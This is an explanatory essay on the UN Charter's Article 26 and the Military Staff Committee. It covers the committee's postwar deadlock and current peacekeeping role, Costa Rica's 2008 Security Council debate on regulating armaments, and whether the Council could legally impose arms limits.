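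The Soviet Union stood alone against the other four members on nine of the 14 disputed articles, but the members split differently on the other five. France and the United Kingdom wanted the Council to be able to appoint a supreme commander with separate land, sea and air commanders under him, while China, the United States and the Soviet Union preferred a simpler text. China and France wanted the right to withdraw their contingents for self-defence or in a national emergency, and the other three refused. Western governments later blamed the failure mainly on Soviet opposition. That was largely fair, but the Western powers had not settled all the details among themselves.

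### The deadlock

In June 1947 the Council took the agreed articles first and provisionally adopted them within two weeks. It then failed to settle the permanent members' contributions and adjourned on 15 July without considering the other disputed articles. The officers kept discussing the force for another year. In the summer of 1948 the Committee told the Council that it could not complete the task because its members still disagreed about the principles. No government has ever signed an Article 43 agreement.

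This failure also affected the regulation of armaments. The 1948 principles tied each state's limits to its Charter obligations, but the Committee could not tell a government what forces it had to provide to the Council. A plan to cap each country's forces needed some idea of that minimum, and only the Article 43 talks could have supplied one.

Governments then found ways to act without the Committee. When war broke out in Korea in 1950, the Council asked members to put their troops under an American commander. That November the General Assembly recommended that states keep units ready for UN service, and urged the Council to bring Articles 43 and 47 into effect. According to the United Nations, the Council did not consider the recommendation on Articles 43 and 47. UN peacekeeping later came to rely on troops that governments volunteer for each mission, directed by the Secretariat, the UN's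 permanent staff. In August 1990 the Council asked the navies enforcing its embargo on Iraq to coordinate through the Committee "as appropriate", but the navies made their own arrangements.

### Did it ever work on armaments?

The records suggest that the Military Staff Committee did not help plan the regulation of armaments under Article 26. The Council's instructions to the Committee in 1946 and 1947 concerned Article 43, and there is no record of the Commission for Conventional Armaments suggesting a study for the Committee's officers.

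The clearest official statement is in Hansard's *HC Deb 22 November 1956 vol 560 cc104-5W* (1956), where the British Foreign Office minister Douglas Dodds-Parker answered a written question about Articles 26, 43 and 47. He wrote that Article 26 had never come into effect because the Council and the Assembly had chosen to pursue disarmament through bodies they set up for the purpose. His government saw no reason to believe that action under Article 26 would do better. He attributed the Committee's lack of progress to a separate cause, the disagreement over Article 43. He did not explicitly say that its officers had never discussed arms limits. But the Council argued about the subject until 1952, and if the five general staffs had given advice on it, that advice would very probably have come up in those debates.

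### What the Committee does now

The Committee now works almost entirely on UN peacekeeping. Its rules require a meeting at least every fourteen days, or about 26 a year. It held 33 in 2023, according to a mid-2024 article by the think tank Security Council Report in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. The annual report that accompanies the UN Military Staff Committee's *Letter dated 17 December 2024* (2024) lists 42 meetings on 48 topics. Twenty of that year's briefings dealt with current peacekeeping operations and political missions. Officers also heard about budgets, disinformation, digital technology and a working group on defence against drones. The report restates the Committee's full mandate, including the regulation of armaments, but lists no meetings on that subject.

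The chiefs of staff do not attend in person. In 2024 generals or admirals led the Chinese, French, British and American delegations, and a navy captain was Russia's acting representative. The chair rotates monthly among the five delegations. *Military Staff Committee Liaison Officers* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) describes a secretariat of two people, a liaison officer and an administrative assistant. The liaison officer's post rotates among nationals of the five permanent members. The first holder kept it for twenty years, and in 1981 the Committee limited each turn to five years.

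Elected Council members have regularly attended the Committee's meetings since 2010, but always by invitation, because Article 47 gives seats only to the permanent five. At first, the five consulted alone, then admitted the elected members for part of the meeting before asking them to leave. The Committee began letting them stay throughout under the French chairmanship of February 2024, and officers from elected members attended every meeting that year. Just Security also describes the Committee inviting diplomats to observe, since some missions to the UN do not involve their military advisers in Council business and a few have no adviser.

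The Committee has visited peacekeeping operations since 2014, beginning with Haiti. It made no visits between 2018 and 2021, first because problems with host countries' visas kept Russian officers away and then because of the pandemic. The visa problems continued after the trips resumed, so the Committee changed the format of its 2024 missions, one to Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the other to Ethiopia and Somalia. Officers from the African Union's military staff committee took part in both. The Committee writes a report after each visit but has not formally released one since 2018, because every member must agree to the release and Russia withholds its agreement for trips that its officers could not join.

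Some of the Committee's advice reaches the Council. In February 2024 the chair sent the Council a military assessment of the UN's withdrawal from the Congo, which recommended that the Secretariat keep plans ready for closing any of its eleven peacekeeping operations at short notice. Usually, though, the officers advise their own countries' diplomats, who may or may not use the advice. The chairs of the Council's sanctions committees brief it on their year's work, but as of mid-2024 the Military Staff Committee had never done so.

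In its *Letter dated 11 February 2025* (2025), the UN Military Staff Committee informed the Council of a planned visit to the UN mission in South Sudan that April. The United Nations (2026) still listed the Committee among its conferences and meetings in January 2026.

### Abolition, review or revival

In December 2004 a panel of former ministers and senior officials, which Secretary-General Kofi Annan had appointed to study threats to peace, recommended abolishing the Committee by deleting Article 47 and every reference to the Committee in Articles 26, 45 and 46. It argued that the role the drafters gave the five powers' chiefs of staff in 1945 was no longer appropriate. The rest of Article 26 would have stayed, so the Council would have kept its duty to formulate plans and lost only its designated adviser. Annan endorsed the proposal in March 2005.

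Deleting the Committee from the Charter requires an amendment ratified by two-thirds of all UN members, including all five permanent members. Russia favoured a stronger Committee and had no reason to agree. Even deletions that nobody opposes can stall. At the World Summit of September 2005, world leaders resolved to delete the Charter's outdated references to "enemy states" and its chapter on the Trusteeship Council, which had finished its work in 1994, but both are still in the text.

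The summit's leaders agreed only to ask the Council to consider the Committee's composition, mandate and working methods. They set no deadline and did not say what the review should achieve. Nineteen years later the UN Military Staff Committee was still considering these questions, and cited the summit's request as its guide. Its members have little reason to hurry, since any answer that changed the membership or the mandate would also need a Charter amendment.

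Russia wanted to revive the Committee by involving it in the planning and conduct of UN missions and opening it to all fifteen Council members, an idea it repeated in the Council's 2008 debate on arms regulation. The Council had agreed in November 2000 to consider using the Committee to strengthen peacekeeping, but nothing substantial followed. The Western permanent members, especially the United States, were unlikely to give Russian and Chinese officers a say in directing their troops. By then the Secretariat also had its own military adviser and planning staff, and most countries that supply peacekeepers would not have had a seat even on a fifteen-member Committee.

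The Committee has nevertheless adopted part of Russia's proposal informally. All fifteen Council members now send officers to its meetings, and the Committee's members visit missions and comment on their plans. None of this needed an amendment or a Council vote, but the Committee still has no authority over any operation.

### Does Article 26 need the Committee?

A government that disliked a plan would have only a weak objection if the Council had made it without the Committee. The government could argue that the Council had skipped a required step, because the word "shall" in Article 26 also governs the phrase "with the assistance of" the Committee. But the article makes the Council alone responsible, and assistance is less than approval. If the Committee's help were a condition, its five officers could prevent the Council from carrying out a Charter duty by failing to agree among themselves.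 Article 29 also lets the Council create whatever subsidiary bodies it needs.

The Commission for Conventional Armaments is the obvious precedent, but governments have interpreted it differently. Its members cited Article 26 in their principles, which implies that they thought they were doing the work the article required. In 1956, Dodds-Parker treated the special commissions as the reason nobody had used Article 26. If he was right, the commission shows that the Council can plan arms limits without the Military Staff Committee, but not that such a plan would fulfil Article 26.

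The Council could avoid the question by having a commission or a group of experts write the draft and then asking the Committee to comment. The officers could not do much more than that, with a staff of two and expertise mainly in peacekeeping. They would not have to be unanimous. In April 1947 the Committee sent the Council both its agreements and its disagreements, and marked each text with the delegations that supported it. The Council would need to ask for advice in that form, because one member's refusal has been enough to keep the field reports unpublished.

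States outside the Council would have less say. The United Nations recorded that a Canadian suggestion at San Francisco led to Article 44, which lets a country outside the Council vote on how the Council uses that country's troops. Delegates made no similar rule for a country whose weapons a plan would limit. The Committee's duty to invite a country whose help it needs is a weak substitute, because officers from the five permanent members decide when they need that help.

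## What did Costa Rica attempt in 2008, and what followed?

In November 2008 Costa Rica asked the Security Council to resume its duty under Article 26 and to use the Military Staff Committee to carry it out. Costa Rica was an elected member of the Council and held its presidency that month. The presidency rotates and carries little power, but its holder can propose a subject for an open debate, in which states outside the Council may also speak. The members agreed to hold the debate on 19 November. According to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 1* (2008), a briefing published before the debate, the Council had not returned to the article since it dissolved the Commission for Conventional Armaments in 1952.

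### A country without an army

Costa Rica has had no army since December 1948, when the winners of a short civil war abolished it. Its president in 2008, Óscar Arias, had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1987 for a plan to end the wars in Central America. Panama, which also had a seat on the Council, had no army either. In early November, Jorge Urbina, Costa Rica's UN ambassador, told reporters that this gave the two countries some "moral authority" on the subject, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President*.

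The same fact weakened Costa Rica's case with governments that feared their neighbours, because Costa Rica would give up nothing under a limit on armaments. Even Libya's delegate, who called the country an example to all states, said that its geography had helped. The United Nations' press summary of the debate, *Security Council Stresses Concern at Increasing Global Military Expenditures*, includes his speech.

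Urbina wanted to talk about development but found it hard to raise in the Council. Article 26 gave him a way to do so because it refers to the least diversion of resources to armaments. He told the reporters that meeting the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty, hunger and disease by 2015, would cost $72 billion a year. He said governments could take this money from their military budgets if they felt safe enough.

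The goals would have cost about a twentieth of what the world spent on its armed forces in 2007. Security Council Report quoted an estimate of $1,339 billion for that year from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose figures are the most widely used. That was 45 per cent more in real terms than in 1998.

But the poorest regions could not have supplied the money. In 2007, Africa spent $18.5 billion on its militaries and Central and South America spent $43.9 billion. Even if every government in both regions had disbanded its forces, the savings would have fallen about $10 billion short. North America spent $596 billion. A plan that freed large sums for development would have had to limit the biggest spenders, some of which could veto it.

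The debate also helped the campaign for an arms trade treaty, which would set common standards for selling weapons abroad. Costa Rica and several other states had brought the proposal to the General Assembly in 2006. By the autumn of 2008 a group of government experts had reported on it, and the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had voted for a working group open to every member. Urbina told reporters that this work and the Council debate were connected, but that the Assembly set general policy on arms while the Council had to make specific plans.

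The treaty would cover much less than Article 26 does, because it dealt only with weapons that crossed a border. A government could comply with it and still build as many tanks for its own army as it could afford. Pakistan's delegate made a similar point in the debate, asking for rules on production, stockpiles and military imbalances as well as on transfers. But the treaty already had sponsors and a place to negotiate it, which a plan under Article 26 lacked.

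### What the concept paper proposed

In *Letter dated 10 November 2008 from the Permanent Representative of Costa Rica*, Urbina (2008) sent the Council a paper to guide the discussion. He argued that the historical situation had ruled out work on Article 26 for forty years after the resolutions of the 1940s, but that it had changed in the 1990s and the Council now needed to return to the duty.

Article 26 has the Council submit its plans to the members, but Urbina wrote that the Assembly would approve them. He probably took this from resolution 41(I), which he cited, and under which the members were to consider a plan at a special session of the Assembly. The change was politically useful in 2008 because it would have given a vote to the 177 states without a Council seat.

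He asked the Council to start considering "concrete and actionable proposals", with support from the Secretariat and the "all too obscure" Military Staff Committee. He did not propose a working group, a first subject or a reporting deadline. He added that the work would be a chance for the Council to review the Committee's composition and mandate, as the 2005 World Summit had asked.

Urbina's economic argument was that governments are liable to spend too much on their forces without coordination. Suppose two neighbours each spend 4 per cent of national income on armies meant mainly to deter each other. If both cut to 2 per cent, the balance between them stays roughly the same and each has money for other things. If only one cuts, it is exposed, so neither wants to go first.

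Urbina proposed that neighbouring states agree on levels of military spending, and that the Security Council and regional organisations guarantee that each state kept to them. He thought this would protect countries more reliably and cheaply than mutual deterrence. The proposal bears on the problem that had stopped the Commission for Conventional Armaments. The majority in 1948 had made international confidence a condition for limits but had no means of producing it. Urbina also thought states needed confidence before they would disarm, but he suggested a guarantee that might create some.

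He did not explain how the guarantee would work. A guarantor has to know when a state is cheating, and military spending is hard to measure. In the debate, Chile's envoy put his country's defence spending at 1.09 per cent of national output, while Security Council Report listed it at 3.6 per cent for 2006. Both figures could be honest, because definitions of military spending differ. SIPRI, for example, counts military pensions and some paramilitary police, which many defence ministries leave out. Under an agreed ceiling of 2 per cent, Chile would have complied by its envoy's figure but not by Security Council Report's.

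Governments were also poor at reporting their weapons. The Assembly had set up the UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 so that states could declare their imports and exports of major weapons, but in 2007 only 66 countries, about a third of the membership, sent in data.

The guarantor must then respond to a violation. For the Council, this would mean using its Chapter VII powers, which any permanent member can veto, though Urbina did not mention this. A state allied with a permanent member would have had little to fear from cheating, and its neighbours little reason to rely on the guarantee.

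Europe had already tried regional ceilings on weapons, though not on budgets. In 1990, NATO and Soviet-bloc states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Inspectors can count tanks more easily than they can audit a budget, and governments destroyed tens of thousands of weapons under the treaty. But Russia suspended its participation in December 2007. In the debate, Armenia's delegate complained that one country in the South Caucasus had exceeded its ceiling and that the region was in a severe arms race.

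Croatia's delegate gave a more encouraging example, the limits that the 1995 peace settlement for Bosnia placed on armies in the former Yugoslavia. Those limits took effect while a large NATO-led force was in Bosnia. The example supports Urbina's idea that a guarantor makes limits possible, but few regions could expect a guarantor to send so many troops.

### The debate of 19 November

Thirty-eight governments and the Holy See spoke over nearly five hours. Arias chaired the meeting and later spoke for Costa Rica. He said Article 26 had been a dead letter "in the vast cemetery of intentions for world peace". He wanted a gradual reduction in military spending, which he put at $3.3 billion a day worldwide, and he wanted it especially in developing countries. He said he had not come to lobby for drastic cuts or the abolition of armies, and he conceded that neither the UN nor the Council could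 decide how much a country spent on arms and soldiers.

President Óscar Arias thought the UN could decide how much aid a country received. His government was promoting what it called the Costa Rica Consensus, under which creditors would forgive debts and donors would provide money for developing countries that spent more and more on schools, health care, housing and the environment and less and less on weapons and soldiers. He said the price of one combat plane would buy 200,000 computers for students. He also asked the Council to support regional security agreements and governments to support the arms trade treaty.

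Arias overstated the UN's control over aid, most of which comes from national governments and development banks. Viet Nam's delegate put the UN's own spending on all its programmes at about $20 billion a year, or six days of military spending at the rate Arias gave. The Consensus would also have put pressure only on countries that needed aid, so a rich state with a large army would have lost nothing by ignoring it. Only Arias's request for support for regional agreements was within the Council's usual powers, and nothing he asked for required the Council to write a plan.

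The permanent members avoided the question Costa Rica had raised. In the United Nations summary, none of their five speeches mentions Article 26. Zalmay Khalilzad, for the United States, recommended voluntary arrangements. One was the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which more than 90 states cooperated to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and missile technology. Another was the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members control exports of conventional arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses.

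Khalilzad also praised the Council's binding resolution 1540 of 2004. According to *Disarmament in the Security Council*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Council acted under Chapter VII and obliged all states to refrain from helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States therefore had no objection in principle to the Council making rules about weapons for every country. But resolution 1540 was aimed at terrorists and smugglers, and it did not limit the permanent members' own arsenals. A plan under Article 26 would be only a proposal, but it would have to cover those arsenals to be a general system.

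Vitaly Churkin of Russia repeated his country's call for a stronger Military Staff Committee and supported the statement Costa Rica had drafted for the Council. Britain's ambassador, John Sawers, described British cuts in nuclear weapons and the benefits of an arms trade treaty. Zhang Yesui of China wanted states to remove the causes of insecurity and pursue conventional arms control through existing multilateral bodies.

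Jean-Maurice Ripert of France, speaking for the European Union, came closest to answering the concept paper. He said it was difficult to adopt one rigid scheme for every region, since other regions did not have the EU's solidarity or its view of threats. He also warned that regional arrangements should not weaken agreements that covered several regions. His first point was a fair criticism of Urbina's plan, because the neighbours who most need a limit are those who distrust each other most, which makes them the least likely to agree on one.

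Security Council Report had predicted the permanent members' reluctance in a briefing before the debate. It noted that they were stressing that the Council should not encroach on the General Assembly's work on disarmament, an argument they seldom made on other subjects. It suggested that they might really want to keep control over decisions about their own weapons, and perhaps to protect their arms exporters. This is an inference about motives, but Khalilzad's praise for resolution 1540 is some evidence for it, since a government that worried mainly about the Assembly's rights would have had doubts about that resolution too.

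The elected members were divided. Jan Grauls of Belgium said investing in armed forces was a sovereign decision, but that a state which invested more in mediation, conflict prevention and development would need fewer arms. Croatia's delegate pointed out that some countries emerging from war needed to rebuild their armies and police, so lower spending would not always make them safer. Dumisani Kumalo of South Africa thought the Council could do far more to cut the flow of weapons into conflicts, particularly through the example of its own members.

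Among the elected members, Indonesia supported Costa Rica most directly on Article 26. Its ambassador, Marty Natalegawa, said that the Council had not carried out its legal function of preparing concrete plans for UN members, though he did not want it to act as a legislature. Viet Nam's delegate quoted the article's wording about the least diversion of resources to armaments, then said that the central role in disarmament belonged to the General Assembly and its bodies.

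### The states outside the Council

Twenty-three governments without a seat on the Council took part, and they disagreed about whether it should do this work at all. John McNee said Canada would welcome actionable proposals under Article 26, because the existing disarmament bodies seemed unable to produce new treaties. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the UN's main forum for negotiating such treaties, had indeed been deadlocked since 1996. Peter Maurer of Switzerland suggested smaller tasks that suited the Council better than a global scheme. It could propose plans for particular conflicts, monitor regional agreements, send fact-finding missions and have peacekeepers watch for arms trafficking.

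Benin and Morocco blamed the Council's inaction for rising military budgets. Benin's delegate attributed part of the deadlock in disarmament to the Council's marginal role, and Morocco's said the absence of a plan had encouraged states to spend more on weapons. Neither gave evidence, and it is hard to believe that many defence ministries based their budgets on the Council's inaction. Governments arm against rivals, and the Council's failure to settle disputes probably affected them more than its failure to write a plan.

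Abdullah Hussain Haroon of Pakistan objected that giving the Council responsibility for collective security would alarm most developing countries, which had no seat there. Colombia's delegate called Article 26 visionary but insisted that the Assembly must discuss and agree on any new initiative. Norway's delegate said arms control negotiations should be open to every state. Qatar's delegate, like Urbina, read the article as requiring the Assembly's agreement.

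A final vote in the Assembly would answer only part of this objection, because whoever writes the first draft decides which weapons it covers and whose forces are the baseline. Other states can do little but accept or reject it. Countries outside the Council would have needed a role in the drafting, but the concept paper offered them only regional partnerships.

Guatemala's delegate disagreed with Urbina that the Council and the Assembly had clearly separate roles in disarmament. He also saw no clear line between the roles of the UN and regional organisations. The overlapping commissions of 1946 to 1952 support his view.

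Reviving the Military Staff Committee for this purpose had little support. Argentina's delegate thought it was unrealistic, and McNee said that any decision to do so would need much consultation and further study. Russia was the only state to press for a larger role for the committee, and Churkin spoke of giving the Council timely information, not of limiting arms.

Much of the day went to other subjects, as many speakers turned to the illicit trade in small arms, nuclear disarmament or the arms trade treaty. Delegates from Africa and Latin America described small arms as the weapons that were actually killing their people. Hugo Siles Alvarado of Bolivia asked whether the legal arms trade was any less deadly than the illicit one, and blamed wars on the countries that promoted the arms industry. He was one of the few speakers to mention arms production, which a system for regulating armaments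 would almost certainly have to cover.

### What the Council agreed to

At the end of the meeting, Urbina read out a presidential statement, the result he had told reporters he wanted. But all fifteen members must accept such a statement, so it could contain only what the least willing government would allow.

The text borrows wording from Article 26 without naming it. The members called the regulation and reduction of armaments, "as appropriate", one of the most important measures for promoting peace with the least diversion of the world's resources, but they did not mention that the Charter makes the Council responsible for planning such measures. The omission is unlikely to have been an oversight, because the same text cites Article 25 and Chapter VIII of the Charter.

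Urbina had asked the Council to start considering concrete proposals. In the statement, the members called for "further efforts" on arms control from governments, regional organisations, the Secretariat and the UN's funds and programmes, but not from the Council itself. They did not mention the Military Staff Committee. The Council said only that it intended to keep following the issue, and did not request a report or set a date for another meeting.

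The members also removed the guarantee Costa Rica had wanted, that the Council would ensure neighbours kept to agreed levels of military spending. Instead, they expressed support for measures that governments adopted themselves to reduce their spending, "where appropriate". They recalled that states must carry out the Council's decisions and promised to monitor compliance, but the Council had taken no decision on arms regulation.

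Costa Rica did get some of what it wanted on military spending. The Council's members stated their concern at rising military expenditure and urged all states to devote as many resources as possible to development. They also endorsed keeping armaments at the lowest appropriate level, but left each government to judge what level was appropriate. None of this is binding, but it recorded that even the largest military spenders regarded the rise in spending as a problem.

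Before the debate, Security Council Report had listed a statement of this kind among the Council's options. Members could recognise the issue and then turn to strengthening collective security in general, which was easier for those who did not want to discuss arms. Most of the statement takes this approach.

Costa Rica could have proposed a resolution creating a working group on Article 26. The resolution might have been exempt from the veto as a procedural matter, but it would still have needed nine votes, and apart from Costa Rica, only Indonesia had clearly asked the Council to do its part under the article. A defeated resolution would have left Costa Rica with less than the statement did, so choosing the statement was reasonable.

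### After the debate

No plan followed the 2008 debate. UNODA's overview of the Council's disarmament work opens with a quotation from Article 26 and includes the debate, but it lists no plan and no second debate on the article. The overview is selective, but it would very likely include the first plan in the Council's history. The Council's larger meetings on weapons since then have been about nuclear arms. In September 2009, at a summit that President Obama chaired, the members committed to the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and in March 2024 Japan chaired a ministerial meeting on nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation.

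The Council adopted its first resolution devoted to small arms in September 2013, with Russia abstaining. The resolution dealt mainly with illicit transfers and breaches of the Council's own arms embargoes. It set no limits on what governments could make or keep for their own forces.

The arms trade treaty succeeded without the Council. The General Assembly called conferences in 2012 and 2013 that could adopt a text only by consensus, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus in March 2013. The sponsors took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3. China and Russia were among the 23 states that abstained.

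The treaty came into force in December 2014. It forbids states from authorising an arms export if it would break a Council embargo, or if they know the arms would be used for genocide or certain other grave crimes. In other cases the exporting state must assess the risk that the weapons will contribute to serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, and must refuse the export if the risk is overriding.

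The treaty's preamble cites Article 26 and repeats its aim of the least diversion of resources to armaments. The Assembly adopted this text five years after the Council had avoided naming the article. But the treaty is not a plan under Article 26. The Council did not formulate it, and its rules do not limit the size of armies. Three states blocked the treaty at a conference that worked by consensus, and its sponsors got around them by taking it to a majority vote in the Assembly. Costa Rica had no such option in the Council, where a single permanent member could have vetoed a plan.

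Military spending kept growing. SIPRI's estimate for 2024 was $2,718 billion, about twice its figure for 2007, or about a third more after adjusting for US inflation. The world economy grew too, so spending was 2.5 per cent of world output in both years. Neither the Council's expression of concern nor the treaty had reduced that share.

In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, world leaders asked the Secretary-General to analyse how rising military budgets affected the UN's development goals. António Guterres published his report a year later and warned that military spending could reach $6.6 trillion by 2035 if the trend continued. Urbina had asked for work of this kind in 2008, with the Secretariat's help, but he wanted the Council to use it for a plan. The Council discussed Article 26 for a day at Costa Rica's initiative but never began work on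 the plan.

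## What could a plan under Article 26 oblige states to do?

A plan under Article 26 would be a proposal that governments could reject, so it would not by itself oblige any state to limit its weapons. The Security Council has stronger powers under Chapter VII of the Charter, which it has used to order individual states to give up weapons and to order all states to pass laws about them. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether it could use those powers to impose general arms limits. The Council has never had to decide, because it has never produced a plan.

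### Which steps a permanent member can veto

Any nine members of the Council could put the subject on the agenda and probably set up a body to draft a plan, but the vetoes of October 1949 show that a permanent member could block approval of the finished text. It is less clear whether a veto could also stop the Council from sending governments a draft it had not approved, because the Soviet Union abstained when the Council did this in 1948 and 1949.

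Governments knew at the time that the voting rule was an obstacle. In April 1949 the General Assembly asked the permanent members to use the veto less. The agenda of the UN Security Council's *452nd meeting* (1949), on 18 October, included both "the problem of voting in the Security Council" and the regulation of armaments. The Council did not change the rule, and the Soviet Union vetoed two armaments drafts the same day.

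Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is trying to settle the dispute peacefully. Article 26 is outside the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement, so a permanent member could vote on limits to its own forces and veto them. Any plan the Council approved would therefore contain only terms that all five permanent members could tolerate.

### "Submitted to the Members"

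Article 26 requires the Council to submit its plans "to the Members of the United Nations" and does not mention consideration or approval by the General Assembly. Urbina's concept paper for Costa Rica in the 2008 debate first described plans "to be considered by the General Assembly", but four paragraphs later it described plans "to be approved by the Assembly".

The rest of the Charter counts against his reading, because the drafters named the General Assembly when they meant it. Article 24 requires the Council to send its annual reports to "the General Assembly". Article 11 allows the Assembly to make recommendations "to the Members or to the Security Council or to both", which treats the members as distinct from the Assembly in which they sit. The drafters also said so when they wanted the Assembly's approval, as for the UN's agreements with specialised agencies under Article 63.

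Urbina's best evidence is resolution 41(I) of 1946, under which UN members would consider a plan at a special session of the General Assembly. Security Council Report reads it as "in effect" reaffirming what the Charter already required of the Council. An Assembly resolution cannot amend the Charter, but this one shows how the members understood Article 26 eighteen months after they signed it. The members also expected states to ratify whatever the Assembly approved, so even on Urbina's reading the Assembly's vote would not bind anyone.

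His reading matters more for who could stop a plan. The Assembly decides important questions by two-thirds of the members voting, so if all 193 voted, 65 votes against would defeat a plan. If the Assembly's approval were legally required, those 65 states could block a plan that the other 128 wanted. Under the Charter's own wording, they could refuse it only for themselves, and any government could accept a plan the Assembly had rejected or decline one it had approved.

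### How a state accepts or refuses

Article 26 does not even oblige governments to reply to a plan. By contrast, members of the International Labour Organization must put each new labour convention before their parliament or another competent authority, normally within a year, although they need not ratify it. The Council could write a similar timetable into a plan, but governments would be free to ignore that too.

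States would usually accept a plan by ratifying a treaty. A government could perhaps accept one less formally, but only if it meant its words as a legal commitment. The International Court of Justice (1986), the UN's principal court, considered whether informal promises were binding when Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contras, the rebels fighting its government. The U.S. Congress had found that the Nicaraguan government had broken promises it made in 1979 to the Organization of American States, the regional body for the Americas, in a letter enclosing a "Plan to secure peace". The court found no legal undertaking in these documents and called the promise of elections an "essentially political pledge". It added that even if the pledge had been binding, Nicaragua had made it to the organisation, which alone could monitor it, and the United States had no right to insist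 on it.

By the same reasoning, a government does not legally accept an armaments plan's limits by voting for the plan in the Assembly or praising it in a speech. If it makes a binding promise to the UN alone, its neighbours gain no right to enforce that promise.

UN members could bind unwilling states by treaty only if they wrote the limits into the Charter. Under Article 108, an amendment takes effect for all members once enough of them have ratified it, currently 129 including the five permanent members. A state that had voted against the limits would then have to obey them or leave the UN. Amending the Charter is harder than making an ordinary treaty, and it gives each permanent member a second chance to refuse.

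### Is the Council breaking a duty?

Under Article 26, the Council "shall be responsible for formulating" plans. This could mean only that the task belongs to the Council, or it could require the Council to carry it out. Urbina read it as a requirement and wrote of an "obligation". The drafters used more direct language for other tasks, such as the annual reports that the Council "shall submit", and anyone can check each year whether it has submitted one.

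The two readings are compatible, because an organ with sole responsibility for a task can hardly be free never to attempt it. The duty is to try, not to reach agreement, so the Council has a good defence for the years up to 1952. It has not tried since then, which is harder to defend.

Even a clear breach would have no obvious remedy. Only states can be parties to contested cases before the International Court of Justice, so nobody could sue the Council or the UN there. A government might instead sue the permanent members for failing to act in good faith, but the Court can hear a case only against a state that has accepted its jurisdiction. Of the five, only the United Kingdom accepts it in general, with exceptions.

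The Marshall Islands tried something similar in 2014, when it accused the nuclear powers of failing to negotiate disarmament. In 2016 the Court dismissed its case against the United Kingdom on the president's casting vote, before either side had argued the substance. It found that the two governments had no legal dispute when the case began.

An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice is the more promising route. Under Article 96, the General Assembly or the Security Council may ask the Court about any legal question. The Council has done so only once, in 1970, over South Africa's presence in Namibia. The Assembly, where no state has a veto, could ask whether Article 26 obliges the Council to formulate plans and whether decades without an attempt amount to a breach.

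If asked for an advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice would probably confirm the Council's duty to formulate plans, since the text is fairly plain, but it would be unlikely to say what a plan should contain or when it should be finished. The opinion would also not be binding. In 1996, at the General Assembly's request, the Court advised unanimously that states must pursue nuclear disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. Thirty years later, they have not concluded any. An opinion on Article 26 would give campaigners a better argument and might embarrass the Council into holding another debate. The Assembly could get much the same effect more easily by asking the Council to include Article 26 in its annual report.

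### The case against imposed limits

The wording of Article 26 suggests that the Council could not order states to respect a ceiling on their arms without their governments' consent, because a Council with that power would have no need to submit plans to the UN's members. The article's place outside the chapters that contain the Council's specific powers supports this reading, as does the members' expectation in 1946 that states would ratify any limits.

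The US Congress had also accused Nicaragua of building up its forces beyond any defensive need, and took this as proof of planned aggression. In its 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice called the accusation irrelevant because international law contains no rules limiting a state's armaments except those that the state itself accepts, "by treaty or otherwise". It said that this principle was valid for all states without exception. In the same judgment the Court praised the Contadora process, in which Latin American governments were negotiating a settlement for Central America that included arms reductions and verification. The judges evidently did not object to limits that governments negotiated for themselves.

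There is also a fairness argument against ordering states to limit their arms. Each permanent member can veto the Council's decisions, so no order could limit the arms of any of the five without its consent, and only the other 188 states could be bound by limits they had refused. Article 26 leaves every state the right to refuse, and the permanent members would be using their position to take that right from everyone but themselves.

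### The case for Chapter VII

The opposing argument starts from the promise governments made when they joined the UN to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 39 lets the Council determine whether there is "any threat to the peace". If it finds one, it can order measures short of force, and those listed in Article 41, such as trade embargoes, are only examples. The usual protection of states' domestic affairs from UN interference does not apply to enforcement under Chapter VII, and Article 103 makes duties under the Charter prevail over those in other treaties.

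On this view, the principle that the International Court of Justice set out in 1986 does not prevent the Council from acting. The Court allowed for rules that a state accepts "by treaty or otherwise", and the Charter is a treaty that every UN member has accepted. Earlier in the judgment, the Court thought it conceivable that a state tied to an international organisation could give up some of its freedom over its own elections, and it examined the organisation's founding treaty to see how far the commitment went. Applying the same method to armaments leads to the Council's powers under Chapter VII.

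The case was also narrower than the principle suggests. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation about disputes under multilateral treaties, and the judges ruled by eleven votes to four that they had to respect it. They therefore decided the main claims under customary law, the unwritten rules that come from what states do and accept as binding. They considered whether one state could use another's arms build-up to justify its own conduct. They were not asked what the Security Council could order, and they did not discuss it.

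Article 26 lets the Council plan for ordinary times, when nobody threatens the peace and no emergency justifies an order under Chapter VII. This weakens the argument that Chapter VII would make Article 26 pointless. The Council could also use a plan as a draft for an order. Governments would then have to obey the order, but the plan itself would have no more force than before.

Under Chapter VII, the Council has to find a threat, and its measures have to address that threat. In 1977 it found that South Africa's acquisition of arms was a threat to the peace and forbade all states to supply the country with arms. Finding that the world's tanks and rifles threaten the peace wherever they are, including in the hands of states that have attacked nobody, would be a much larger step and would turn an emergency power into a general one.

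### Iraq in 1991

In resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, the Security Council imposed detailed arms limits on one state, Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait the previous August and been driven out by an American-led coalition. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and every ballistic missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres, under international supervision, and to promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraq kept its tanks, aircraft and shorter-range missiles.

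The resolution is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of what the Court had said five years before, since the Council set limits on a sovereign state's armaments. Iraq did accept the terms, on 6 April, but it had just lost a war and the formal ceasefire depended on its acceptance, so its consent was hardly free. The Council did not treat Iraq's consent as essential afterwards. In October 1991 it approved plans for long-term monitoring of Iraq's weapons industry and demanded that Iraq comply unconditionally. Iraq rejected the plans for two years before accepting them.

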